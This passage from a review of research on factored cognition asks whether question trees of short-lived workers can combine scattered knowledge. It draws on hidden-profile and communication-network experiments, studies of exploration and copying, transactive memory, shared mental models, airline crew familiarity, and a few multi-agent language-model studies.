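Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replaced the fixed procedure with a controller that chooses what to request next. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller bases its choice on these reports and on estimates of how repetitive or informative the last message was. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, provide a relevant fact that nobody has shared, or contribute if it has said little. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, since it is the most likely to have something new.

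With 12 language models on HiddenBench tasks, the best controller averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% for agents that simply took turns. It also beat agents that had all the facts but no discussion, which averaged about 70%. This controller followed fixed rules, and more complicated controllers did slightly worse. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the request directed at quiet agents, and it also fell considerably when they removed the request for an unshared fact.

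The size of the improvement is uncertain because the controllers and the agents that took turns may not have faced the same tasks. Their scores appear to come from 45 trials per model for the controllers and 195 for the agents that took turns. On a separate set of travel-planning problems, the best controller reached 67%, compared with 50% for taking turns. The system also tries every available request before committing to one, which requires many messages that never appear in the discussion. This makes it less efficient, but it isn't evidence that scattered facts can't be combined.

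### Asking for a fact without knowing it exists

A worker who can't tell which of her facts matter elsewhere has little reason to pass them on. In a question tree she doesn't have to volunteer them, because another worker asks her questions. The hidden-profile results therefore count most against divided work in which people report only what seems important to them, and less against Ought's design, as long as the person asking can find the right questions.

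In the evacuation problem, a worker might first ask all four leaders whether the tunnel is open. One could reply that a supply truck was heading there. The leader who knows about the fire would truthfully say that she has no information about the tunnel. If the worker then asks everyone what happened to the truck, she learns about the fire. Two rounds of questions are enough, but only if the worker follows up on a detail that may seem unimportant. If she stopped after the first round, she would send the villagers to East Town.

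She could instead ask everybody for everything they know, which is easy when each person has only one fact that the others lack. The experiments with AI agents show that a more general request can work too, even if whoever makes it doesn't know what is missing. But the agents in the evacuation problem each had only eight facts to choose from, and Córdova's participants had 18. A worker who has read one chapter of a novel may have hundreds. If asked for a fact that the other readers lack, she may well not choose the one that explains why the hero crashed his car.

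## Experiments on who talks to whom

Anyone in a hidden-profile discussion can speak to anyone else, but most pairs of workers in a question tree never communicate. Psychologists began testing the effects of such restrictions in the late 1940s. Alex Bavelas, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had described a group as a set of people with channels between them, and his student Harold Leavitt compared four arrangements of these channels.

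### Five people looking for a shared symbol

Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, seated five students around a table with partitions between them. Each student had a card showing five of the same six symbols. Every card lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five. The students had to find it by passing written messages through slots, and Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create four networks:

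- In the wheel, one person can write to all the others, who can write only to him.
- In the Y, one person can write to three others, and one of those three is the only link to the fifth.
- In the chain, the five form a line and can write only to their neighbours.
- In the circle, the two ends of the chain can also write to each other.

A group in any of these networks can solve the problem with eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. In theory, the circle is the fastest. If writing a message takes one step and people write at the same time, the circle can finish in three steps, although it then needs 14 messages. The wheel needs five steps because the person in the centre has to write four answers one after another.

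In practice the wheel was faster. Leavitt gave 15 problems to each of 20 groups, five groups per network, with these average results:

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds for the group's fastest correct solution | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
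| Enjoyment of own job, out of 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel groups usually put the person at the centre in charge by the fourth or fifth problem. The circle groups never settled on a method. Their members mostly sent messages until they received an answer or could work one out, and 17 of the 25 said afterwards that the group needed a plan.

The differences in speed are less certain than they appear in the table. On the last problem, the chain groups took from 28 to 220 seconds. Leavitt thought that writing and passing cards took so much of the time that he had not really tested the networks for speed. However, the wheel's best times were reliably faster than the circle's.

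One group made many of the wheel's errors. Some of its students realised they could save time by sending only the symbol missing from their card. The man in the centre took these symbols for answers and passed them on. Workers in a question tree could easily make the same mistake, since the reader of a short reply can't see what its writer was thinking.

The circle groups made the most errors but corrected about 61% of them before the end of the problem, compared with about 37% for the chain groups. A student who received a wrong answer could sometimes reply that it was impossible because the symbol wasn't on his card. In a strict question tree, answers only go upwards, so a worker whose facts contradict the final answer never sees it and can't object.

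### The work of getting organised

Leavitt's problem was easy once someone had all the information. The psychologist Marvin Shaw (not the Marjorie Shaw of the 1932 puzzle experiments) later compared networks on harder problems, such as arithmetic with several steps. In a 1964 review of this research, he concluded that centralised networks like the wheel tend to do better on simple problems, while decentralised ones like the circle tend to do better on complex problems. He suggested that a hard problem overloads the person in the centre, who must read and decide everything while the others wait.

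Every worker who asks sub-questions in a tree is at the centre of a small wheel, so she may be overloaded in the same way. She can pass some of the load to another worker, but then she has to write another question and read another answer.

Herbert Simon, who wrote the watchmaker parable, and Harold Guetzkow thought such comparisons mixed up a group's task with the job of getting organised to do it. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955) separated the two. In a wheel, only one person is the obvious choice to collect the information. Members of a circle have to agree on who will do it, and they can discuss this only with their neighbours. Guetzkow and Simon gave groups time between problems to discuss how to organise themselves. Few circle groups found an efficient arrangement, but those that did were about as fast as the wheels. On this view, a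 restrictive network makes it harder to find a good way of working but doesn't necessarily slow the work afterwards.

More time doesn't always solve this. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups with a centre used it, and groups in which everyone could write to everyone mostly did so. But groups in which each person could write to several others, but not all, appeared completely disorganised.

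This is encouraging for factored cognition, because the structure of a question tree determines in advance who collects the answers. However, Leavitt had already divided the problem into cards, whereas a worker in a question tree would have to divide it herself.

A good network may also depend on the people who built it. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), players in an evacuation game could change their connections between rounds, and by the fourth round they did better. The experimenter then put 567 new players into copies of 40 of these networks. With the copied connections alone, the new players did no better than the original players had in their first round. They lacked both practice at the game and a shared history, so we can't tell which mattered more.

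### Exploring and copying

Leavitt's students only had to collect facts. When people have to search for a good solution, talking can also lead them all to adopt the first decent idea and stop looking for a better one. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between exploration (trying something new) and exploitation (using what already works).

Many researchers study who talks to whom with a simulated problem in which each solution is a row of zeros and ones with a score. With 15 digits, there are 32,768 possible rows. In the easiest version, each digit affects the score independently, so a searcher can improve one digit at a time until she reaches the best row. In harder versions, the effect of each digit depends on several others. Suppose a two-digit row scores 5 if it is 00, 3 if it is 01 or 10, and 9 if it is 11. A searcher who starts at 00 and changes one digit at a time, keeping only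 improvements, will never reach 11, because either change lowers her score to 3. Interdependence therefore creates dead ends, which researchers call local optima.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching such a landscape in 2007. Each simulated person copied the best solution among her contacts if it was better than her own, and otherwise tried changing a digit. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else improved quickly but then got stuck. Good solutions spread more slowly when people could see only their neighbours, but those groups ended up with better ones.

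Suppose a person searching alone has a 10% chance of finding the best solution. If 16 people search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. But if all 16 copy the first good solution and continue from there, the group's chance is closer to the 10% chance of a single search.

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), the psychologists Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone studied real people in similar networks. Participants guessed numbers and could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when there was an equally good alternative.

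A larger experiment gave the opposite result to Lazer and Friedman's. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Each player could see the choices and earnings of three others. The researchers compared eight networks, and groups did better in those that spread information quickly. Players in these networks also explored more, which suggests that fast communication did not simply lead everyone to copy.

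Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, argued that both results could be right because the people in them copied differently. They simulated 100 people who each looked at three contacts. Under one rule, a person considered the best of the three solutions, and under the other, the most common one. She adopted that solution if it beat her own, and otherwise tried changing a digit of her own.

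Slow networks did better when people copied their best contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution. Copying the most common solution delays agreement, so the group keeps exploring and benefits from a network that spreads good solutions widely. Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, which fits this explanation, but Barkoczi and Galesic didn't know what rule the players were using.

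A later experiment with real people also fits it. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists searched for better statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it improved on their own. The groups in slower networks consistently found better solutions.

These simulations don't show that complete isolation is best. On hard problems, Barkoczi and Galesic's simulated people scored higher on average when they followed the most common of three solutions than when they worked entirely alone. However, a question tree doesn't need a high average. If the worker who asked the question can recognise the best of 16 answers, the other 15 can be poor.

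### Early agreement and intermittent contact

People can also copy each other's interpretation of the facts. Hutchins, who studied the ships, explored this with groups of small artificial neural networks, each representing a person interpreting a situation. Within each network, compatible ideas strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other until one coherent interpretation remains. For example, a sailor who sees lights at night might conclude that a ship is approaching or moving away, and either conclusion affects how she interprets other signs.

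When the simulated people communicated heavily from the start, they tended to settle on the same interpretation, even if the evidence favoured another. A slight early preference could spread before anyone had properly considered the evidence. If they worked separately first, some might reach the right interpretation and others the wrong one, so the right one remained available. The simulation shows how communication could make a group's judgement worse, but not how often this happens on a real bridge.

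Talking some of the time may be an alternative to talking constantly or never. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. Some participants could see the others' solutions in every round, some only in certain rounds, and some never.

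Groups with constant contact had better solutions on average than groups without contact, but found the shortest route less often. Groups with intermittent contact found it about as often as those without contact and also had good solutions on average. Their solutions improved most in rounds when members saw each other's work after a period apart.

The best route found by participants who never saw each other's work was about as good as the best found by those with intermittent contact. A computer can measure each route and choose the shortest, which strongly favours isolation for problems whose answers are easy to score. When it is hard to tell which answer is best, the isolated participants' poorer average matters more.

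Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their best solution had much the same effect as constant contact, raising the average but reducing exploration. This complicates Almaatouq's suggestion that software should save a group's best plan so far. Saving the plan for final submission should do no harm, but giving it to every new worker as a starting point could make them all explore similar solutions.

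### When the pieces have to be combined

Independent search works if at least one person can reach the solution alone, but adding more people doesn't help if each of them needs another person's discoveries. Derex and Boyd (2016) studied the second kind of problem in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. Participants combined ingredients to make a virtual remedy against a virus, and their discoveries became ingredients for later remedies. To make the most complex remedies, they had to combine the products of different lines of work.

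*Collective minds*, a review of research on networks and group thinking, describes an experiment in which six people either worked together throughout (fully connected) or worked in three pairs that twice exchanged members (partly connected). According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), nobody in the fully connected groups discovered the most complex remedies, compared with 58% in the partly connected ones. When everyone could see everyone else's work, they tended to follow the same line and never developed the second one they needed. The pairs could develop different lines and combine them later.

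The experiment supports separating people for a while but counts against separating them permanently. The people who changed pairs also took what they had learned with them. In a question tree, a worker higher up, working from written reports, has to recognise that the two products are worth combining and then combine them.

Some models also suggest that a moderate amount of contact is best. In Derex, Perreault and Boyd's *Divide and conquer* (2018), culture accumulates fastest in a population with an intermediate degree of separation. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) describes a model in which people with more contacts develop their techniques further but discover fewer different ones. The average payoff is highest when people have a moderate number of contacts. The best number depends on the model's assumptions, so we can't use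 it to decide how many links a tree should have.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate*, simulated 16 people searching a landscape of solutions. Each person can see nearby solutions and some more distant ones that match their own skill. A person can copy the best contact by moving to that contact's position. They can also collaborate, which earlier models had left out, by asking contacts what they would try from the asker's current position. A cardiologist, for example, might see a next step that a gastroenterologist would miss.

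On hard problems, a group's best solution was worse than that of people working alone if members copied each other, and better if they collaborated. Groups connected in a line did better than fully connected groups when members copied, but worse when they collaborated. But if nobody copied, most members didn't benefit from the best member's discovery, so Akçakır and colleagues recommend collaborating first and copying later.

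Asking a sub-question is much more like collaborating than copying, because a worker can describe her progress and ask someone else what to try next. This is encouraging for factored cognition. However, the simulated helpers have the asker's exact position on the landscape, whereas a real worker would have to explain hers in writing.

The simulated people also benefit because their skills differ. If everyone had the same skill, asking a contact would reveal nothing the asker couldn't already see. Ought assumed that all workers have the same background, and HCH consists of copies of one person. Such workers can still look up different facts or pursue different lines, but they may miss the same things. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan's *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) describes another model, in which differences in skill helped groups with complex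 tasks when people had many connections but hurt them when people had few. So giving the workers in a sparse tree different skills might not be enough.

The benefit of separation may also depend on whether people are gathering facts or proposing theories. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Jesse Shore, Ethan Bernstein and David Lazer asked networks of 16 people to work out the details of an imaginary terrorist attack from clues. The networks differed in clustering, which is high when a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. Members of highly clustered networks gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. Clustering may help people avoid looking for the same clue twice but also lead them to agree on what the clues mean.

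If so, the best arrangement would let workers share facts but develop their explanations separately. A strict question tree keeps both facts and explanations from passing between branches. Workers in different branches could find the same fact independently, which mostly wastes time. But a worker who never sees a fact from another branch may also reject the right explanation, and adding workers who are missing the same fact won't help.

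### How information can cross a tree

Information can still travel between separate branches through the workers above. Suppose a worker three levels below the top discovers something that matters to a worker at the same level in a different main branch. The discovery has to go up to the top and back down, through five people. If the first worker reports it and each of the five has an 80% chance of passing it on, it arrives about 33% of the time (0.8^5).

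A worker at the top can also create something like intermittent contact. She can ask three people to work on a problem separately, read their answers, and then give the best idea from each to three new people. This preserves the early independence that helped in the experiments and lets the new workers combine ideas from different branches. But Bernstein's participants looked at each other's routes themselves and knew where they were stuck. In the tree, the worker at the top chooses what the new workers see, and they haven't tried anything yet.

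AI agents can communicate in similar networks. Yunxuan Li and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that when language-model agents debated a question, those that read only some of the others' answers did about as well as those that read them all, with less computation. Many links between agents may therefore be removable without much loss. However, every agent had the whole question, so each could still find the answer without the agents it never heard from.

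## Experiments and surveys on knowing who knows what

Being able to write to other people helps little if you don't know which of them has the answer. People who live or work together gradually learn whom to ask, and in the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that this gives them a kind of shared memory. He called it transactive memory, which consists of the knowledge divided among a group's members and their knowledge of who knows what. If transactive memory explains why experienced groups do well, then Ought's workers lack an important advantage, because they arrive as strangers and leave after 15 minutes.

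### A directory in each person's head

Wegner compared people to computers with separate memories, which can share information if each keeps a short directory of what the others hold. He identified three processes that a group needs to do the same. Its members must learn who knows what, pass new information to the person who should remember it, and work out whom to ask when they need it again.

Suppose three people run a small theatre, and two of them notice that the third, Ana, understands the building's licences. When a letter about fire regulations arrives, they give it to her without studying it. A year later a director wants candles on stage, so the two ask Ana. They never have to learn the regulations and can spend their time becoming good at something else.

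*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) describes several ways people fill in their directories. With a stranger, they guess from stereotypes about age and sex. Later they agree on who is responsible for what, notice each other's interests, and remember who had access to information, such as who took a phone call. Only the last has an obvious equivalent in a question tree, where a worker who gives chapter three to a helper knows that the helper has read it.

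### Couples with a new division of labour

Wegner and his colleagues tested whether couples have such a system by trying to disrupt it. They reasoned that telling people how to divide up what to remember would confuse partners who already divided it differently, but not strangers, who had no existing arrangement.

They recruited 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner, and others with someone of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair had eight minutes to memorise 64 items on seven subjects, including food, history and television. They studied the same cards without talking, and expected to take a test together. For some pairs, the experimenters first divided the subjects between the two people and asked each to remember the items on their own subjects. After five minutes with a jigsaw puzzle, the two people separately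 wrote down what they remembered. An item counted for the pair if either of them had it:

| Items remembered by the pair | No assigned subjects | Assigned subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

The assignment clearly hurt the couples, but the strangers' improvement could easily be due to chance. (The paper also gives a second pair of averages for the strangers, 25.4 and 30.8, without explaining the difference.) When nobody assigned subjects, the couples' advantage over strangers was only just statistically significant.

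Couples had a better idea than strangers of who knew what. On average, partners agreed about which of them knew more on 5.5 of the seven subjects, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 for people guessing at random. It is less clear that they used this knowledge to divide the work. Without assigned subjects, each member of a couple remembered 18.9 of the 64 items on average. If they had remembered items at random, partners would have had about 5.6 in common, and they actually had about 6.4. There is therefore no sign that partners were leaving items for each other to remember, although a few very memorable items could hide a small effect. The couples remembered more than strangers because each person remembered more.

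Assigning subjects to couples also harmed each partner's own memory. People working with their partners did worst when the experimenters assigned them subjects they already considered their own. They remembered 17% of these items, compared with 28% for people working with strangers. Wegner and colleagues compared this to a tennis stroke that falters when the player analyses it. But they hadn't predicted the result, and only 21 pairs provided enough data for the comparison. The couples did as well as the other pairs on the jigsaw, so they had not simply lost interest.

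Later research is mixed on whether couples benefit from remembering together. *Features of Successful and Unsuccessful Collaborative Memory Conversations in Long‐Married Couples* notes that strangers tend to remember fewer items when they recall things together, and that results for couples and other close groups vary.

The 1991 experiment is a reason not to impose a new division of labour on people who already have one that works. Workers in a question tree are more like the strangers in that experiment, who did no worse when someone else assigned their subjects.

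### Groups that learned to build a radio together

Couples differ from strangers in many ways besides knowing who knows what, so Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) brought strangers into the laboratory and trained some of them together. They taught people to assemble a radio from a kit, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone met theirs for the first time. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

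To measure transactive memory, judges watched videotapes of the groups and rated how far members specialised in different parts of the procedure, how well they worked together, and how much they trusted each other's knowledge of radios. Liang and colleagues concluded that training together had helped mainly because it developed transactive memory. However, a judge who sees a group make few mistakes may rate it as well coordinated, so the ratings could partly reflect the performance they were supposed to explain.

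Members who trained together had also got to know each other and practised working in a group, which could have explained their better results. Moreland, Argote and Ranjani Krishnan tested these explanations in a follow-up published in 1996. In some groups, members trained alone and then did a team-building exercise. In others, they trained in groups but built the final radio with new people. Neither kind of group did as well as those whose members trained and then built the radio together.

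Of these, the people who changed groups are most like the interchangeable workers in a question tree. They had learned the job and practised it in a group, but they didn't know what their new colleagues were good at.

### Notes in place of joint training

In an experiment published in 2000, Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky tested whether training together helped groups because people learned about each other's skills or because they learned to communicate. Members of some groups trained together, and members of others trained apart. In a third set of groups, members trained apart but received written notes on each other's skills before they built a radio together. These groups did about as well as those that had trained together, and better than those that had trained apart without notes.

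This result is encouraging for factored cognition because it suggests that strangers can use a written directory almost immediately. An experiment with a limited number of groups could miss a modest difference, so it doesn't show that notes work exactly as well as joint training. The result also fits the hidden-profile experiments in which groups shared more facts when researchers told them who was expert in what.

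However, the notes provided only the first of Wegner's three processes. The group members could still see the whole radio and talk to each other, so they could decide who should do what and ask for help when they were stuck. They had also all learned the whole procedure. To write the notes, the experimenters had to assess each person's skills, which they could do because they knew in advance what building a radio involves. On an open research problem, people may not know which skills matter until somebody has made progress.

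### Questionnaires in the workplace

Researchers can rarely decide how real teams train, so most evidence from workplaces comes from questionnaires. In 2003, the management researcher Kyle Lewis published a scale of 15 statements that team members rate by how much they agree. Five are about specialisation, such as whether each member knows things that the others don't. Five are about credibility, such as whether members trust each other's information without checking it. The last five are about coordination, such as whether the team has few misunderstandings about what to do.

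Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and workplace studies have consistently found that groups with more transactive memory perform better. They also see a gap between the concept and how researchers measure it. For example, a team might have few misunderstandings because its work is easy, even if its members know little about each other's expertise.

*Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) measured the directory more directly, in established work groups. The measure combined how much the members knew, how far they specialised, whether they agreed on who knew what, and whether they were right about it. Members can agree and still be wrong. If everyone in an office believes that Ben understands tax law and he doesn't, they will take their tax questions to the wrong person. Groups that scored higher on the combined measure performed better.

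These directories take time to form, so a worker who stays for 15 minutes would leave before one had begun to develop. *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams* (2004) followed 64 consulting teams of business students. Their transactive memory began to form while they planned their projects. It depended at first on the team's starting conditions, and later on what kind of communication the members had and how often.

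Fausett (2024), in *The Influence of Task Process and Task Structure on Transactive Memory Systems*, combined the results of many studies and found an average correlation of 0.44 between transactive memory and team outcomes. The correlation was 0.65 when outcomes were self-reported and 0.34 when outside observers judged them. Squaring these correlations shows that transactive memory can account for about 42% of the differences in outcomes between teams in the first case and 12% in the second.

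A simple calculation shows how self-reports could produce such a gap. Suppose that people in a cheerful team overrate both their teamwork and their results. Suppose also that cheerfulness adds as much variation to each rating as the thing being rated, and is unrelated to either. If the true correlation is r, the correlation between the two ratings will be:

(r + 1) / 2

A true correlation of 0.34 would then appear as 0.67. We don't know whether cheerfulness affects real ratings this much, but an effect of about this size would explain the whole gap.

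How researchers measure transactive memory seems to matter less. Zhou and Pazos (2020), in *Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems*, found that it made no difference to the results, which were also similar in laboratory and field studies. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010) covered team cognition more broadly and also found that it was positively related to performance.

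Even the lower correlation doesn't show that transactive memory causes good performance, because members of a successful team may stay together longer and so learn more about each other. In *Transactive memory systems in context*, Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues (2019) combined 76 studies and found that the relationship between transactive memory and performance was stronger in countries where people accept large differences in power and feel loyal to their own group. Teams whose members differed more in what they knew had less transactive memory, which resembles Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's finding about sharing information.

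### When members leave

A directory that people learn from experience can become wrong when someone leaves. In a laboratory study, *Group cognition, membership change, and performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007), groups that replaced only some members tended to keep the division of knowledge that the old members had developed. This made them use their knowledge less efficiently and hurt their performance, but it did less harm if the old members first reflected on what they knew as a group. For example, if the person who did the wiring leaves a group that builds radios, the others may give the wiring to the newcomer, even if she is much better at choosing components and one of them could do the wiring.

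When a group loses a member, it may also have nobody responsible for what that person knew. Wegner and colleagues suggested that this happens when a relationship ends. Each person suddenly has to deal with subjects the other used to handle, and may even neglect their own subjects in the confusion.

Changes in membership don't always harm a group. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people. Some groups had a temporary guest or an absent member, and these did better on a task that required reflection, but not on other tasks.

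The effect may also depend on who can talk to whom. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* distinguishes two ways a network can help a group, by giving its members many direct channels and by making clear who coordinates the work. A question tree has few channels, but every worker knows who asked the question and where to send the answer. That is true whoever the worker is, so replacing one shouldn't confuse anybody.

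### A directory for a question tree

Ought's workers never work together long enough to learn who knows what, so any directory would have to be written down or built into the rules for passing on questions. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems* (Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues, 2021), a review of 64 studies, concluded that transactive memory can develop without direct communication between people, so the workers may not need direct contact. Some companies keep directories of their employees' expertise, but employees often resist using them because they would rather ask someone they know, which workers in a question tree couldn't do.

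A directory like Moreland and Myaskovsky's, however, would be almost useless to workers with identical backgrounds, because they have no differences in skill to record. It would have to list what is in each workspace instead, perhaps with one of Ought's pointers beside each entry.

Suppose 1,000 workers have each left one note about a long investigation, and a new worker needs to find one of those notes. She can't read them all in 15 minutes. If somebody has made a directory that sorts the notes under ten headings, each with ten sub-headings that lead to ten notes, she has to look at only 30 lines. Without the directory, she could ask ten helpers to read 100 notes each and report anything relevant. In this case the directory makes the search more efficient but isn't necessary for it to succeed.

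Both methods fail if nobody can tell that a note is relevant. In Li and colleagues' evacuation problem, the fire that blocked the supply truck was a clue about the tunnel, but a worker would probably file the note under "fires" or "trucks". Someone who wanted to know whether the tunnel was open would have no reason to look there, and a helper searching for her might read the note and pass over it. Ana's colleagues at the theatre could hand her the letter without understanding it because they could see that it was about regulations. Directing a fact to the right person is much harder when its importance depends on another fact that the sender hasn't seen.

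A directory also can't create expertise. The radio builders' notes were useful because they described skills that their colleagues still had. In a question tree, nobody stays long enough to become the person others should ask. Later workers can read what earlier ones wrote, but they would have only a few minutes to learn the skill from it. Moreland and Myaskovsky's experiment suggests that written notes can make up for not knowing one's colleagues. It didn't test whether notes can also make up for a lack of training, which would have required giving the radio kit to people who had never built one, along with notes from people who had.

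## Studies of crews and hospital handovers

Airlines often pair pilots who have never met, and hospital doctors take over patients they have never seen. These people are as interchangeable as Ought's workers, but they have trained for years in the same job. Studies of them help separate one kind of context, a general understanding of the work that people can learn beforehand, from another, knowledge of the case at hand that somebody has to pass on.

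### Knowing the job and knowing the situation

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, used to explain and predict what it does. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that good teams have shared mental models, meaning that their members have a similar understanding of the equipment, the task, each other and how they work together. Cannon-Bowers and Salas had noticed that expert teams can often coordinate without talking. When an engine fails, for example, a co-pilot may reach for the right checklist before the captain asks for it.

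According to Lim and Klein (2006), theorists expect shared models to help most when a task is urgent or unfamiliar and people have little chance to talk. If so, workers in a question tree should need shared models badly. They would have some, because workers with the same background would understand the world in similar ways.

Two pilots can share a model of the aircraft and still not know that the left engine has just failed. They also need what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. She defines team situation awareness as the degree to which each member has the situation awareness their job requires. A crew can therefore fail because one person lacks a fact that everyone else knows.

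### Measuring what a team understands

Researchers often measure shared mental models by asking team members to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as airspeed and turning. With eight concepts, each person rates 28 pairs. Software turns each person's ratings into a network that links the most closely related concepts. Suppose two pilots' networks have nine links each, and six of the links appear in both. One simple measure of similarity divides those six shared links by the 12 different links in the two networks combined, which gives 0.5.

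Another method, concept mapping, gives each person a list of actions to place on a chart showing what each team member does and when. Researchers can compare these charts with each other to measure similarity, or with an expert's chart to measure accuracy. The two measures can differ because a whole team may share the same mistake.

To measure situation awareness, Endsley stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the crew questions such as how high they are flying or which aircraft will come too close. She then compares their answers with the simulator's data. This is more objective than asking people how aware they felt, but it measures only what they have in their heads. A pilot who relies on the speed bugs that Hutchins described might not be able to state a speed he could have read correctly a second earlier.

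### Pairs in a flight simulator

John Mathieu and colleagues used the rating method in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000). They had 56 pairs of students fly combat missions on a personal computer. The more similarly the partners understood the task and their teamwork, the better they worked together and performed afterwards.

However, Mathieu and colleagues found that the similarity of partners' models no longer predicted performance once they took into account how well the partners worked together. This suggests that shared models help people by improving how they interact, and isolated workers don't interact. Alternatively, able students may have both learned the game correctly, which made their models similar, and coordinated well for other reasons. The study can't rule this out because it measured the students' models but didn't control who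 had similar ones.

Lim and Klein found similar results outside the laboratory. They studied 71 working teams that had to act together quickly, and expert assessors gave higher scores to teams whose members understood the work in more similar ways.

### What better crews say

Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA, looked for evidence of shared models in what airline pilots said during simulated flights. She compared crews that performed well with crews that performed badly, both in routine flight and after something had gone wrong. Captains of the better crews talked more explicitly about the problem, their goals and their plans.

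Orasanu argued that good crews use quiet periods to prepare. For example, a captain might say early on where he would land if fog closed the destination, and what the first officer should check before then. If the fog arrives with a mechanical fault, the crew already has a plan for the fog and can spend its time on the fault. During the emergency, a captain who says what he thinks the problem is gives the first officer a chance to help or object.

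Captains of effective three-person crews were the most explicit, perhaps because more people needed to know the plan. A worker in a question tree could likewise write her plan into each sub-question, although the helpers would then have less time to answer. But Orasanu's comparison doesn't show that explaining more would improve a weak crew. A captain who flies well may have more attention left for talking.

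### Tired crews who had just flown together

In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, published in 1986, the NASA psychologist Clayton Foushee and three colleagues studied how much tiredness harms an airline crew. Twenty volunteer crews of twin-engined jets flew simulated flights. Half flew within two or three hours of finishing three busy days of short flights, and the others after at least three days off. Each flight included an unexpected mechanical fault that gave the crew a lot of extra work.

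The crews who had just come off duty were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer generally rated their performance as significantly better than that of the rested crews. They also talked to each other more. The researchers, quoted on the blog Isegoria, explained that most of these crews had just flown together for three days, while the rested crews usually had no recent experience with each other. They reanalysed the data and found that having recently flown together mattered far more than tiredness.

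This is evidence that familiarity can compensate for some fatigue, but the familiar crews also had more recent practice. They had flown for the past three days, while the rested pilots had been at home. Giving some of the tired pilots new partners would have separated the effect of recent flying from that of working with the same colleague.

In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board looked for a similar pattern in 37 airline accidents that involved crew errors. For 16 of them, it knew whether the captain and first officer had flown together before. Seven of those 16 accidents, or 44%, happened on the pair's first flight together. At four airlines that provided schedules, such flights made up an estimated 2.8% to 10.5% of all flights. Even if the share was 10.5%, an accident was between six and seven times as likely on a first flight together as on a later one.

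That estimate is based on very few accidents, and the airlines that had them may have changed their crews more often than the four airlines used for comparison. The Safety Board also had no record of the crews' history for most of the 37 accidents.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. Thomas and Petrilli (2006), in *Crew Familiarity*, analysed observations of 154 ordinary airline flights, 31% of them by crews who had not recently flown together. These crews made more errors but did not differ significantly in how well they dealt with them. Thomas and Petrilli concluded that unfamiliar crews were not at greater risk. This doesn't quite follow, because a crew that makes more errors and corrects the same proportion of them is left with more uncorrected errors.

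*Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) found a disadvantage of familiarity. It compared nine US Air Force crews who always flew together with eight who had been together only a short time. In a simulated mission with an emergency, the permanent crews made an average of 4.4 minor errors and the newer ones 2.6. The number of serious errors did not differ. Barker and colleagues suggested that crew members may become careless when they know each other too well. With only 17 crews, the result is uncertain. It also doesn't contradict Foushee's, because flying together for three days is very different from flying together indefinitely.

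Some kinds of teams seem to need familiarity even when their members have had the same training. *A new model for understanding teamwork onboard* (Espevik, 2013) summarises three studies in which teams whose members did not know each other coordinated less efficiently and felt more stress, even when they were experts at the task. Still, airlines routinely form crews from strangers, and nearly all of their flights end safely. Standard training and procedures evidently give people enough shared understanding to do a difficult job together, at least when they can talk.

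### Shared and divided knowledge in 65 studies

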